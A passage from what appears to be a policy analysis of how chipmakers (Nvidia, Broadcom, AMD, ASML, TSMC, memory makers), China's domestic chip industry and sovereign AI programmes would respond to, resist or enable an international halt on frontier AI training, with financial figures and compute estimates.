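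Nvidia uses its financial strength to support the companies that buy its chips. According to Perera's (2026) analysis of the filings, Nvidia said in its quarterly report for the period to July that AI clouds and model makers want a lot of computing but cannot get long-term contracts and cheap loans on their own. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In August 2026, Nvidia announced platforms with six financial institutions to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure.

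Perera finds that Nvidia had a further $23 billion of commitments at the end of October, mostly for conditional equity investments, which it may have to pay by January 2028 even if no customer defaults. Customers also owed Nvidia $81 billion for products it had already delivered, and some customers would be unable to pay promptly after a halt.

Nvidia's role as a financier has limits. Less than two months after introducing deals that gave it a share of an AI cloud's revenue, it reportedly stopped offering them. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) attributes the decision to competition law. Investors have also objected. Nvidia's shares fell 5 per cent in July after news that it might guarantee around $250 billion for OpenAI's data centres in Ohio, according to *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal report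 in Hindustan Times. The companies then reduced the guarantee to $105 billion.

SB Energy is building the Ohio campus in Pike County, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. According to Nvidia's August announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing at the site and can choose to support another 3.75 gigawatts beyond the first 4.25. It also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

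### When the Ohio guarantee would pay

Early reports disagreed about what Nvidia had guaranteed. CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* says the guarantee covers lease payments, but *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) says it covers the value of the data centres. The filings support Dina. Nvidia signed residual-value guarantees, which promise that a building and its lease will be worth at least a stated minimum if the tenant fails. The $105 billion is the combined limit for all nine buildings.

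Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, summarises the terms that Nvidia filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Perera adds details from the guarantee for the first building. Nvidia would have to pay only after several things had happened:

1. SB Energy finishes the building and OpenAI's lease begins. Nvidia expects this for the first building in the fiscal year that starts on 31 January 2028.
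2. OpenAI's local subsidiary misses its rent, and the landlord sends a notice to both the subsidiary and Nvidia. The subsidiary has a period in which to pay. Nvidia then has its own period in which it may pay instead, but it does not have to.
3. If the default is serious enough to trigger the guarantee, Nvidia checks the claim and chooses what to do. It can take over the lease, tell SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end.
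4. Somebody else rents or buys the building. If the proceeds are below the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the difference.
5. OpenAI must repay Nvidia.

If Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum of $10 billion for a building and another company pays $9 billion for it, Nvidia owes $1 billion. After a halt, there might be few buyers because every laboratory would have spare computing capacity. If the best offer was $4 billion, Nvidia would owe $6 billion. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would be worth little by then, because OpenAI would probably have paid the rent if it could.

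If a halt came in 2027, none of the guarantees would be in force yet, so SB Energy and its lenders would bear the loss on unfinished buildings. They would also have a strong reason to finish the buildings despite the halt, since Nvidia's protection starts only after completion. Even after completion, Perera points out, SB Energy may sell a building and keep the right to any later payment from Nvidia, which would leave the buyer and the buyer's bank with the loss.

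The full $105 billion is less than five months of Nvidia's profit at the October rate, so the guarantee alone would not endanger the company. But the events that would stop OpenAI from paying its rent, and so make the guarantee fall due, would also cut Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in OpenAI. If OpenAI does well, the guarantee can end early, because one of the conditions for ending it is that OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

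Nvidia stands to gain far more from chip sales at the site than it could lose on the buildings. Webull reports that Nvidia estimates each generation of hardware there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and a 20-year lease leaves time for several generations. Huang said in August that he expected OpenAI to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia computing through 2030. OpenAI has little reason to keep replacing its chips at that rate unless its models and sales keep improving. In a halt, losing those upgrade sales would matter more to Nvidia than the guarantee.

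### What Huang said about slowing down

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the industry's best-known opponent of a slowdown during the September argument over Amodei's essay, though his statements were more nuanced than the headlines about them.

On 14 September Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when President Trump telephoned and called the fears about AI a hoax. Huang agreed with much of what Trump said and told him that "we" would not let "it" happen. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* took "it" to mean a slowdown, while Politis' *«Τα ρομπότ δεν θα καταλάβουν τον κόσμο»* took it to mean America handing an advantage to China. Huang may have meant both, since Trump had just argued that a slowdown would help China.

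At the same event he said that if AI companies felt out of control, "pausing, pacing, those are all voluntary things they could do", according to Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. A later headline dates this remark to August, but he made it at the September event. He dismissed predictions of catastrophe as unscientific. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* reports that he also praised Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over such fears, for his courage in speaking out. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent that day as investors worried that spending on AI might slow.

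Four days later he told CBS News that the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero, but added that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, thinks his position has hardened, because going as fast as possible regardless of others is the opposite of pacing.

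Huang discussed safety again in a long interview that the New York Times published on 23 September. He told Ezra Klein that laboratories should not ship products they cannot control, and that if they had no way to contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he also supported outside safety auditors and expected the computing used for evaluation to grow tenfold. When Klein mentioned the laboratory employees' July letter, which describes the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, Huang replied that nobody was forcing the laboratories to ship untested products.

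Huang wanted each company to answer for its own products and to stop when it found a problem. He saw no need for new laws, as he said in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, and he rejected a binding limit on companies that believed their work was safe. His view is weakest on competition, since a laboratory that stops alone may lose customers to one that continues.

Huang's view also suits Nvidia's business. A laboratory that trains a model, tests it for months and never releases it has still bought the chips. Tenfold growth in evaluation would increase sales, and outside audits would not reduce them. In September Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord on AI, which asks companies for internal controls and outside audits. Nvidia can support a lot of safety work before its own revenue is at risk, though this does not prove that Huang was insincere.

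Huang resigned on 12 November over personal behaviour that broke Nvidia's code of conduct, and the board does not intend to bring him back. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is interim chief executive. Losing a leader whom the president would telephone in public may weaken Nvidia's influence in Washington for a while, but the company's financial interest in continued training has not changed.

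### Export limits and location checks

Nvidia's record on export controls is the best guide to how it might fight a halt. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia has argued throughout that the limits push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set quotas for chip sales to most of the world. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. But in April the Trump administration had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the government said it would allow the sales, and it later asked for 15 per cent of the revenue.

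Nvidia gained little from this success because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. The chip brought in about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

Nvidia then won a larger concession. In December 2025 Trump said that it could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In February 2026 Kress told investors that the US government had approved small amounts, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In November 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, still assuming none from data-centre computing chips in China, though some H200s may have reached the country. Huang once estimated the Chinese market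 at about $50 billion a year, so the company still has much to gain from lobbying.

Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to serve American buyers before selling scarce chips to China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final text in December 2025 omitted it. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported it because it would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. Nvidia's largest customers therefore won't always join it in opposing a restriction, and they might support one that left more chips for them.

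Chip-location rules matter more for a halt. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to transmit their location so that officials could detect smuggling. Inspectors could use the same feature to find chips at a secret training site. Nvidia argued that built-in controls such as remote off switches would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. It also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese regulators had just questioned it about possible hidden controls in the H20. Yet by December 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that lets data-centre owners check the location of their chips. The company can evidently build at least part of what a halt would need, but it objects to a government requirement.

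This record shows that Nvidia has influence, but not that it could defeat a halt the US government wanted. Most of its successes came under a president who already opposed limits on AI, and the April 2025 ban took effect despite its objections. If the US and Chinese governments agreed to a halt, Nvidia could also no longer use its usual argument that Chinese companies will supply whatever American companies do not.

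### Broadcom, AMD and the clouds' own chips

Broadcom helps a few very large customers design chips for their own use. The most important is Google, which works with Broadcom on its TPUs, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to develop 10 gigawatts of its own chips with the company. Nvidia can offer unsold chips to thousands of companies, whereas a chip made to OpenAI's design is of little use to anyone else. Nearly all of Broadcom's large AI customers also train frontier models, so in a halt they would all cut their orders at once.

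Broadcom's long contracts protect it better than Nvidia's one-off sales do. But Broadcom also backs the loans for Anthropic's equipment, so if Anthropic failed, it could lose money on both the contracts and the loans. Its large software business would help it survive. Broadcom would probably resist a sudden halt as strongly as Nvidia, but it might accept one that kept its customers solvent and let them run inference on chips they had already ordered.

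AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in general-purpose AI chips, has much less to lose from a halt. Nvidia's advantage is strongest in training, where thousands of chips must work together and many developers have written their code for Nvidia's software. Inference depends less on these strengths, and buyers care more about the cost of each answer. A halt would shift competition to inference, where AMD has a better chance, though idle training chips would crowd that market at first.

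In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several years. In return, it can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, almost for free, in stages as it buys chips and AMD's share price rises. If a halt stopped the purchases, AMD would lose the sales but keep the remaining shares. Unlike Nvidia under its guarantee, AMD would not have to pay anyone if OpenAI failed.

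The hyperscalers' own chip units have the least reason to defend Nvidia's sales. Google has its TPUs, Amazon has Trainium, and in January 2026 Microsoft introduced Maia 200, a chip built for inference. If Nvidia earned its average margin on the $60.1 billion that hyperscalers paid it last quarter, about $45 billion of that was gross profit. A hyperscaler saves part of that margin on every job it can move to its own chips. While training is advancing quickly, cloud companies cannot easily wait for their own designs to catch up, because customers want the fastest chip now. A halt would remove some of that pressure and give Google, Amazon and Microsoft time to move inference away from Nvidia. Google and Amazon would also lose some business, since Anthropic trains on their chips, but unlike Nvidia they make most of their money from other businesses.

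## Could chip factories and their suppliers enforce a halt?

Nearly all advanced AI chips made outside China, including those designed by Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, depend on five companies: ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for the processors and most of the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the memory. If the governments with authority over these companies ordered them to stop, the supply of new AI chips could run out within months. The millions of chips already in data centres would keep working, and laboratories could still train models on them.

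Stopping chip production would also limit inference, because the same chip can train a model or run one. TSMC therefore cannot supply chips for inference while withholding them for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the tools that governments would have to start developing early. Until such chips exist, cutting off supply would keep cloud companies from expanding inference, which a halt on training alone would allow.

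### ASML's lithography machines

ASML, which has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) also reports sales of 85 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns. Together, the two types print chips for phones, computers and cars as well as AI. Memory makers account for 46 per cent of ASML's machine sales.

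Nobody is close to replacing ASML. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that Chinese rivals had "a very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but independent analysts broadly agree. They estimate that China needs at least ten years, and perhaps as many as fifty, to match today's EUV machines, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

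A halt would hit ASML harder than the factories it supplies, because chip makers buy machines mainly to expand. Suppose a factory with 100 machines grows by 20 per cent a year, buying 20 more. If a halt cuts its growth to 5 per cent, it buys only five. The factory still makes more chips than before, but ASML loses three quarters of the order. ASML has some protection. According to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028, so the first cancellations would only shorten the queue, and more than a quarter of its revenue comes from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own.

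The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. The United States also claims authority over machines that contain American parts, and the two governments disagree about how far that authority goes.

### TSMC's factories and packaging

TSMC had about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and a larger share of the most advanced chips. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," the market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP (The Straits Times, *TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). TSMC also makes Apple's phone processors and many ordinary computer chips. High-performance computing accounts for 68 per cent of its sales, smartphones for 21 per cent and cars for 4 per cent (Toyo Keizai, *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*, 2026). The computing category includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers,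 so AI chips make up less than 68 per cent of sales.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said on the company's October investor call that customers still preferred its method, CoWoS, to rivals such as Intel's EMIB, according to UDN's summary. These packaging lines have few uses outside AI and other very powerful chips. After a halt, they might stand idle while the factories that make the processors switched to other products.

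Samsung and Intel are the nearest alternatives to TSMC, but a customer would have to adapt its design to their factories, which usually takes more than a year. Building new factories takes even longer. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona plant but does not expect mass production there until the third quarter of 2027.

A half-empty chip factory costs almost as much to own as a full one, but TSMC could survive a large fall in orders. Its third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, and 58.7 per cent of that was operating profit. If a halt removed a fifth of the revenue and TSMC cut no costs, its quarterly operating profit would fall by about a third, from $27.4 billion to $18.1 billion. Still without cost cuts, it would make an operating loss only if revenue fell by nearly 59 per cent.

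TSMC's expansion is more vulnerable to a halt. The company plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and is building about 20 factories around the world. Those factories will add fixed costs for years and pay off only if orders keep growing. TSMC would therefore prefer a halt with enough warning to cancel some of the factories. Wong expects that if AI laboratories slowed the development of new models, "chipmakers would feel it quickly".

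Taiwan's economy ministry controls the island's exports, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, on the list of buyers that need a permit. The United States can also restrict TSMC through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. Huawei got around that rule by ordering chips from TSMC through shell companies, which shows that a factory can supply a forbidden customer even when it tries to obey an order. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites estimates that Huawei obtained about 3 million processor dies this way in 2024, enough for roughly 1.4 to 1.5 million finished AI chips.

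### How soon a stop would take effect

A halt takes effect sooner the closer it is to the finished chip in the supply chain. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, factories would keep using the ones they have, and the first effect would be slower growth in chip output, probably after a year or more. Ending repairs and spare parts would also affect the installed machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would see their yield, the share of usable chips, decline within 12 to 18 months. TSMC could cut supply much faster, since it needs only about three months to turn a bare wafer into a finished chip. Stopping packaging or memory supply would work about as quickly once customers had used up their stocks.

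None of these measures affects chips that have already been delivered. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could track new chips from a small number of factories, but that inspectors would have to find existing chips at the data centres and make sure they stayed there. A stop at the factories would barely affect a laboratory with 100,000 idle chips for the first year, so it suits a long halt better than an emergency.

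### Memory makers have other buyers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. Samsung had 38 per cent of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter, SK Hynix 29 per cent and Micron 21 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese maker, had 9 per cent. SK Hynix has led in HBM. UDN's *記憶體台廠利空？SK海力士傳回頭搶攻DRAM市場* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that gives it more than half the market for recent generations. The research firm Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake it in 2027.

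All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also make ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers. By the first quarter of 2026, ordinary DRAM was so scarce that its operating margin was more than 15 percentage points above that of HBM, which gave them good reason to make more of it. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*, reports that the two Korean companies put their flexible capacity into DDR5, the standard memory for new computers, while still delivering the HBM they had promised. Liberty Times' *傳統DRAM賺翻！記憶體廠不簽長約了 竟是「這原因」* reports a Bank of America finding that memory makers were also moving investment from HBM to ordinary memory.

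The memory makers could probably shift much of their AI capacity to other products after a halt, whereas Nvidia has no comparable second market for its data-centre chips. The same wafer area also yields about three times as much capacity when used for ordinary DDR5 memory instead of HBM, according to a Micron engineer's estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

But AI causes part of the shortage. Counterpoint's figures in ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) show that data centres used to install about four AI chips for every ordinary processor and now install about two, partly because AI agents need ordinary processors to carry out their tasks. Each of those processors needs its own memory. A ban on new data centres would remove most of this demand, but a halt on training would leave much of it, since people would still use the agents.

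Prices could also fall quickly. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times that of a year earlier, mainly because prices had risen. If three makers moved their HBM lines to ordinary memory at once, they could end the shortage that made the move attractive. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, after the previous memory boom ended. Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight until the big makers' new factories start production in 2028, so memory makers would find plenty of other buyers if a halt came in 2027, but might not if it came in 2029.

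SK Hynix has the most to lose because HBM brings in more than 40 per cent of its revenue. But it signed long-term contracts earlier than its rivals, and Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) explains that such contracts set both a maximum and a minimum price. The maximum has cost SK Hynix money during the boom, but the minimum would protect it if prices collapsed.

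South Korea has authority over Samsung and SK Hynix, and the United States over Micron. Since December 2024, American rules have also covered Korean HBM sold to China. If only one country ordered a stop, the other's companies could take over some of the orders, but adding HBM capacity takes years, and a new supplier would need longer. China has spent heavily on memory, but none of its memory makers produces HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

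### How the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for the better DUV machines, and that October the United States restricted two older models, the 1970i and the 1980i, on its own, citing their American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and in September 2024 the government began requiring its own licences for both models, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports.

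These limits show that a government can stop a powerful supplier's sales. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. But ASML lost little, because it could sell its EUV machines elsewhere and many DUV machines to China. Its yearly revenue rose from €11.8 billion in 2019 to €32.7 billion in 2025. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) puts China's share of the 2025 total at 29.1 per cent, while IO+, a Dutch technology site, puts it at 33 per cent. ASML expects a share of about 20 per cent in 2026, but because its total revenue has grown, that would still be about €9 billion, slightly less than the year before. A worldwide halt on AI chips would leave ASML without other buyers to replace the lost sales, so it would probably resist harder.

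China responded by buying the DUV machines it still could. It spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026 and now has more than 300 in its factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its engineers expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than a DUV machine can print in a single exposure. This costs more and spoils more chips, but it lets Huawei make AI processors. China also put pressure on the countries behind the limits. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its DUV rules, China announced that it would restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, from August. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

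The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American restrictions, or 240 with an extension, and would then require the United States to impose limits itself. The limits would cover repairs and software updates as well as new machines. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That figure probably includes lost machine sales, since estimates put the service revenue itself at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

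The Dutch government rejected the bill in November and said export decisions must remain a national matter. Its foreign minister repeated during a visit to Beijing that he wanted to keep the bill from passing. The Netherlands had accepted each earlier limit under American pressure, but those limits had let ASML keep most of its Chinese business. A host government becomes less willing to cooperate as the cost to its main company rises.

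### China's own supply chain

China is the main gap in any plan that relies on these companies. Huawei designs its leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures them on DUV machines. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and half of them should be its new Ascend 950PR. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia still shipped 678,000 to China in those months.

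Estimates of the 950PR's performance differ. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) places it between Nvidia's H100 and H200. 莊 (2026), in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*, gives it 1 petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second, in a low-precision format in which the H100 reaches about 2. Nvidia's own figure for the H100 is 3.96, but that assumes the chip can skip half the calculations. By this estimate, a 950PR has about half the raw computing power of an H100. Nvidia's best current chips are several times faster, and the 950PR is mainly designed for inference. Huawei plans a version for training, the 950DT, for the end of 2026.

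That is a weak position for competing commercially but a strong one for breaking a halt. The table shows how many chips Huawei would need to finish each of three training runs in 90 days, based on the chip-days given earlier and assuming that every Huawei chip equals half an H100.

| Run | Huawei chips needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty ceiling, 10^24 FLOP | about 650 | 0.04% |
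| GPT-4 (estimate) | about 13,000 | 0.9% |
| Grok 3 (estimate) | about 300,000 | 20% |

Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the real numbers would be higher, especially for the largest run. Even if they doubled, China could pass a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with a tiny fraction of one year's domestic production. The research firm Bernstein puts China's AI computing in 2025 at only 14 per cent of America's, so China could not easily overtake the American frontier while American laboratories kept training. If they stopped, China could overtake them by continuing to train its own models.

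Production is China's main weakness. SMIC needs about eight months to produce a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, and gets fewer usable chips from each wafer. Memory is another problem. Huawei says it has developed its own high-bandwidth memory, but Downing notes that it has not said who manufactures it. Chinese factories plan to raise their monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Bernstein expects domestic AI chips to cover 39 per cent of Chinese demand in 2026 and all of it by 2028, but Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, thinks the capacity shortage will ease clearly only after about five years.

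China's chip factories still depend on foreign suppliers such as ASML for parts and engineers, and a servicing ban could slow them within two years. However, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Critics of the MATCH Act also argue that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and copy them.

### Few companies to bind, but each is hard to replace

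The chip industry's concentration would make a halt much easier to enforce. Governments would have to regulate only five companies, in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Inspectors could start a register of new chips at the few dozen factories, which would be far easier to monitor than thousands of data centres. The companies could not easily move abroad to escape the rules, because a modern chip factory takes years to build and needs thousands of trained workers.

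Concentration also gives each host government something close to a veto over a halt. If Taiwan refused to stop TSMC, the company could keep making AI chips for as long as its machines and materials lasted, whatever other governments agreed. The United States could threaten sanctions or ask ASML to stop repairing TSMC's machines, but that would also put at risk the supply of chips for American phones, cars and weapons.

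Taiwan has more at stake than any other host of chip factories. TSMC's sales of $122 billion in 2025 equalled more than an eighth of the island's economic output, although part of the money went to foreign suppliers. Many Taiwanese also regard the industry as a "silicon shield" that gives the United States more reason to defend Taiwan, and China more reason not to attack it, while both need its chips. A halt that left TSMC free to make chips for phones, computers and inference would not seriously weaken that shield. A long stop to AI chip production might seriously weaken it, and Taiwan would have particular reason to distrust such a stop if Washington and Beijing had negotiated it without Taiwan.

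But Taiwan also relies on American weapons and political support, so it could hardly refuse a determined US government for long. South Korea is in a similar position. The Netherlands has more freedom, as its opposition to the MATCH Act shows. TSMC's new factories in Arizona and Japan will gradually weaken Taiwan's veto but also increase the number of governments that must cooperate.

Export controls have had a similar double effect. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls make an agreement easier to check by keeping AI chips in fewer countries. American Affairs' *The Scramble for AI Computing Power* warned in 2024 that strict controls might instead speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. The controls have since kept most advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, but have also given China a strong reason to build factories that those countries cannot shut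 down. If TSMC stopped making AI chips while SMIC carried on, China would gain on the United States, so Washington would be unlikely to order such a stop unless Beijing let inspectors into SMIC's factories as well.

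## Why might states with their own AI programmes stay out?

Many governments that make no chips are now buying them. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects in 2026 (Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). A sovereign AI programme is a state-backed effort to own or control AI computing, models or both within the country. Whether such a programme gives a government a reason to stay outside a halt depends on what the government wants from it.

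### Four aims under one name

Some governments mainly want data centres on their own soil, even if a foreign company owns and uses the chips. Others want control over data, so that national law protects hospital records or tax files whichever model processes them. Many adapt an existing model, usually an open-weight one, to their own language or needs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers inside it so that anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. A few want to train frontier models of their own.

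Of these aims, only frontier training conflicts directly with a halt, and it is by far the most expensive. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the cost of adapting an open model at a few million dollars. A domestic data centre that runs models for the government and essential services would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million. A frontier model already costs hundreds of millions to train, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027.

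The more modest aims could still conflict with a badly written rule. A country that adapts a large open model uses little computing itself, but if the rule also counted the computing used to train the original model, almost any change would exceed the ceiling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a halt that permits inference but moves every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres. Even a government that only hosted chips and never trained a model would then have to let foreign inspectors check its machines.

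### What is running and what is only planned

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious programme of the smaller states. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has also produced the Falcon family of open-weight models. Its main project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners inside a planned 5-gigawatt campus.

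Only the first 200-megawatt phase of Stargate UAE is nearly finished (El Colombiano, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*). The whole campus would need about a quarter as much power as the country uses today, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays an unconfirmed Reuters report that the government now wants smaller sites across the country. Some would be underground, and the most sensitive military work might go inside mountains. The aim is to protect them from attack, but inspectors would also find such sites harder to count and enter than one campus in open desert.

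Saudi Arabia's state-owned company HUMAIN aims for 2,200 megawatts and plans to invest more than $100 billion. Most of this has not happened yet, and Woodward and Rogoyski list failure to carry it out among the main risks.

Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the European Union opened bidding on 30 July 2026 for up to seven "gigafactories". Each would hold more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). The European Commission hopes for more than €30 billion in total, with up to €10 billion from public budgets. But Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that nobody has started building and that only €1 billion of the EU's own promised €5 billion is available. The rest depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that politicians have yet to agree. Only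 18 of the 27 national governments have pledged money, about €3 billion between them, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*.

El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission has extended one part of its tender for AI gigafactories to 30 December and expects to choose the winners in early 2027. If the winners meet the target of opening within 18 months, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028. Until then, Europe has a dozen public supercomputers and a network of smaller AI centres.

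India concentrates on using AI. By early 2026 its government had arranged subsidised access to about 38,000 chips of various types, owned by several private companies. The Indian company Sarvam trains models on Indian languages for use in health and education. The UAE is financing a supercomputer in India that runs on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that India measures its sovereignty by how useful the technology is locally, and does not try to match the frontier.

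Japan is paying for selected domestic models and computing in case foreign supply fails. South Korea's programme is more ambitious and, of those described here, conflicts most clearly with a halt. In 2025 its government started a competition in which Korean companies train models from scratch, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the leading models' performance. That October, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and four large Korean companies over several years.

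### What 20,000 chips could do

A state could exceed a low ceiling on training compute with a site much smaller than a gigawatt campus. At 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day, 20,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly three times the estimate for GPT-4. The chips would cost about $600 million at the mid-2025 price. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts, so 20,000 would need 26 to 36 megawatts, less than a fifth of the power for Stargate UAE's first phase.

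The table compares this example with two European machines already operating and one planned gigafactory. It assumes that each machine spends all 90 days on a single training run and that each gigafactory chip equals one H100.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 3 | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom (running) | 5,400 | 0.8 times | 4% | 5 days |
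| The example | 20,000 | 3 times | 13% | 35 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany (running) | 24,000 | nearly 4 times | 16% | 29 hours |
| One EU gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 | 15 times | 67% | 7 hours |

Isambard-AI and JUPITER are scientific supercomputers that many research groups share, so their owners are unlikely to devote either one to training a single model for three months, but they could. An agreement with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would therefore need almost every country with a large supercomputer to join. If the ceiling were near the amount of compute used to train Grok 3, far fewer countries could break it.

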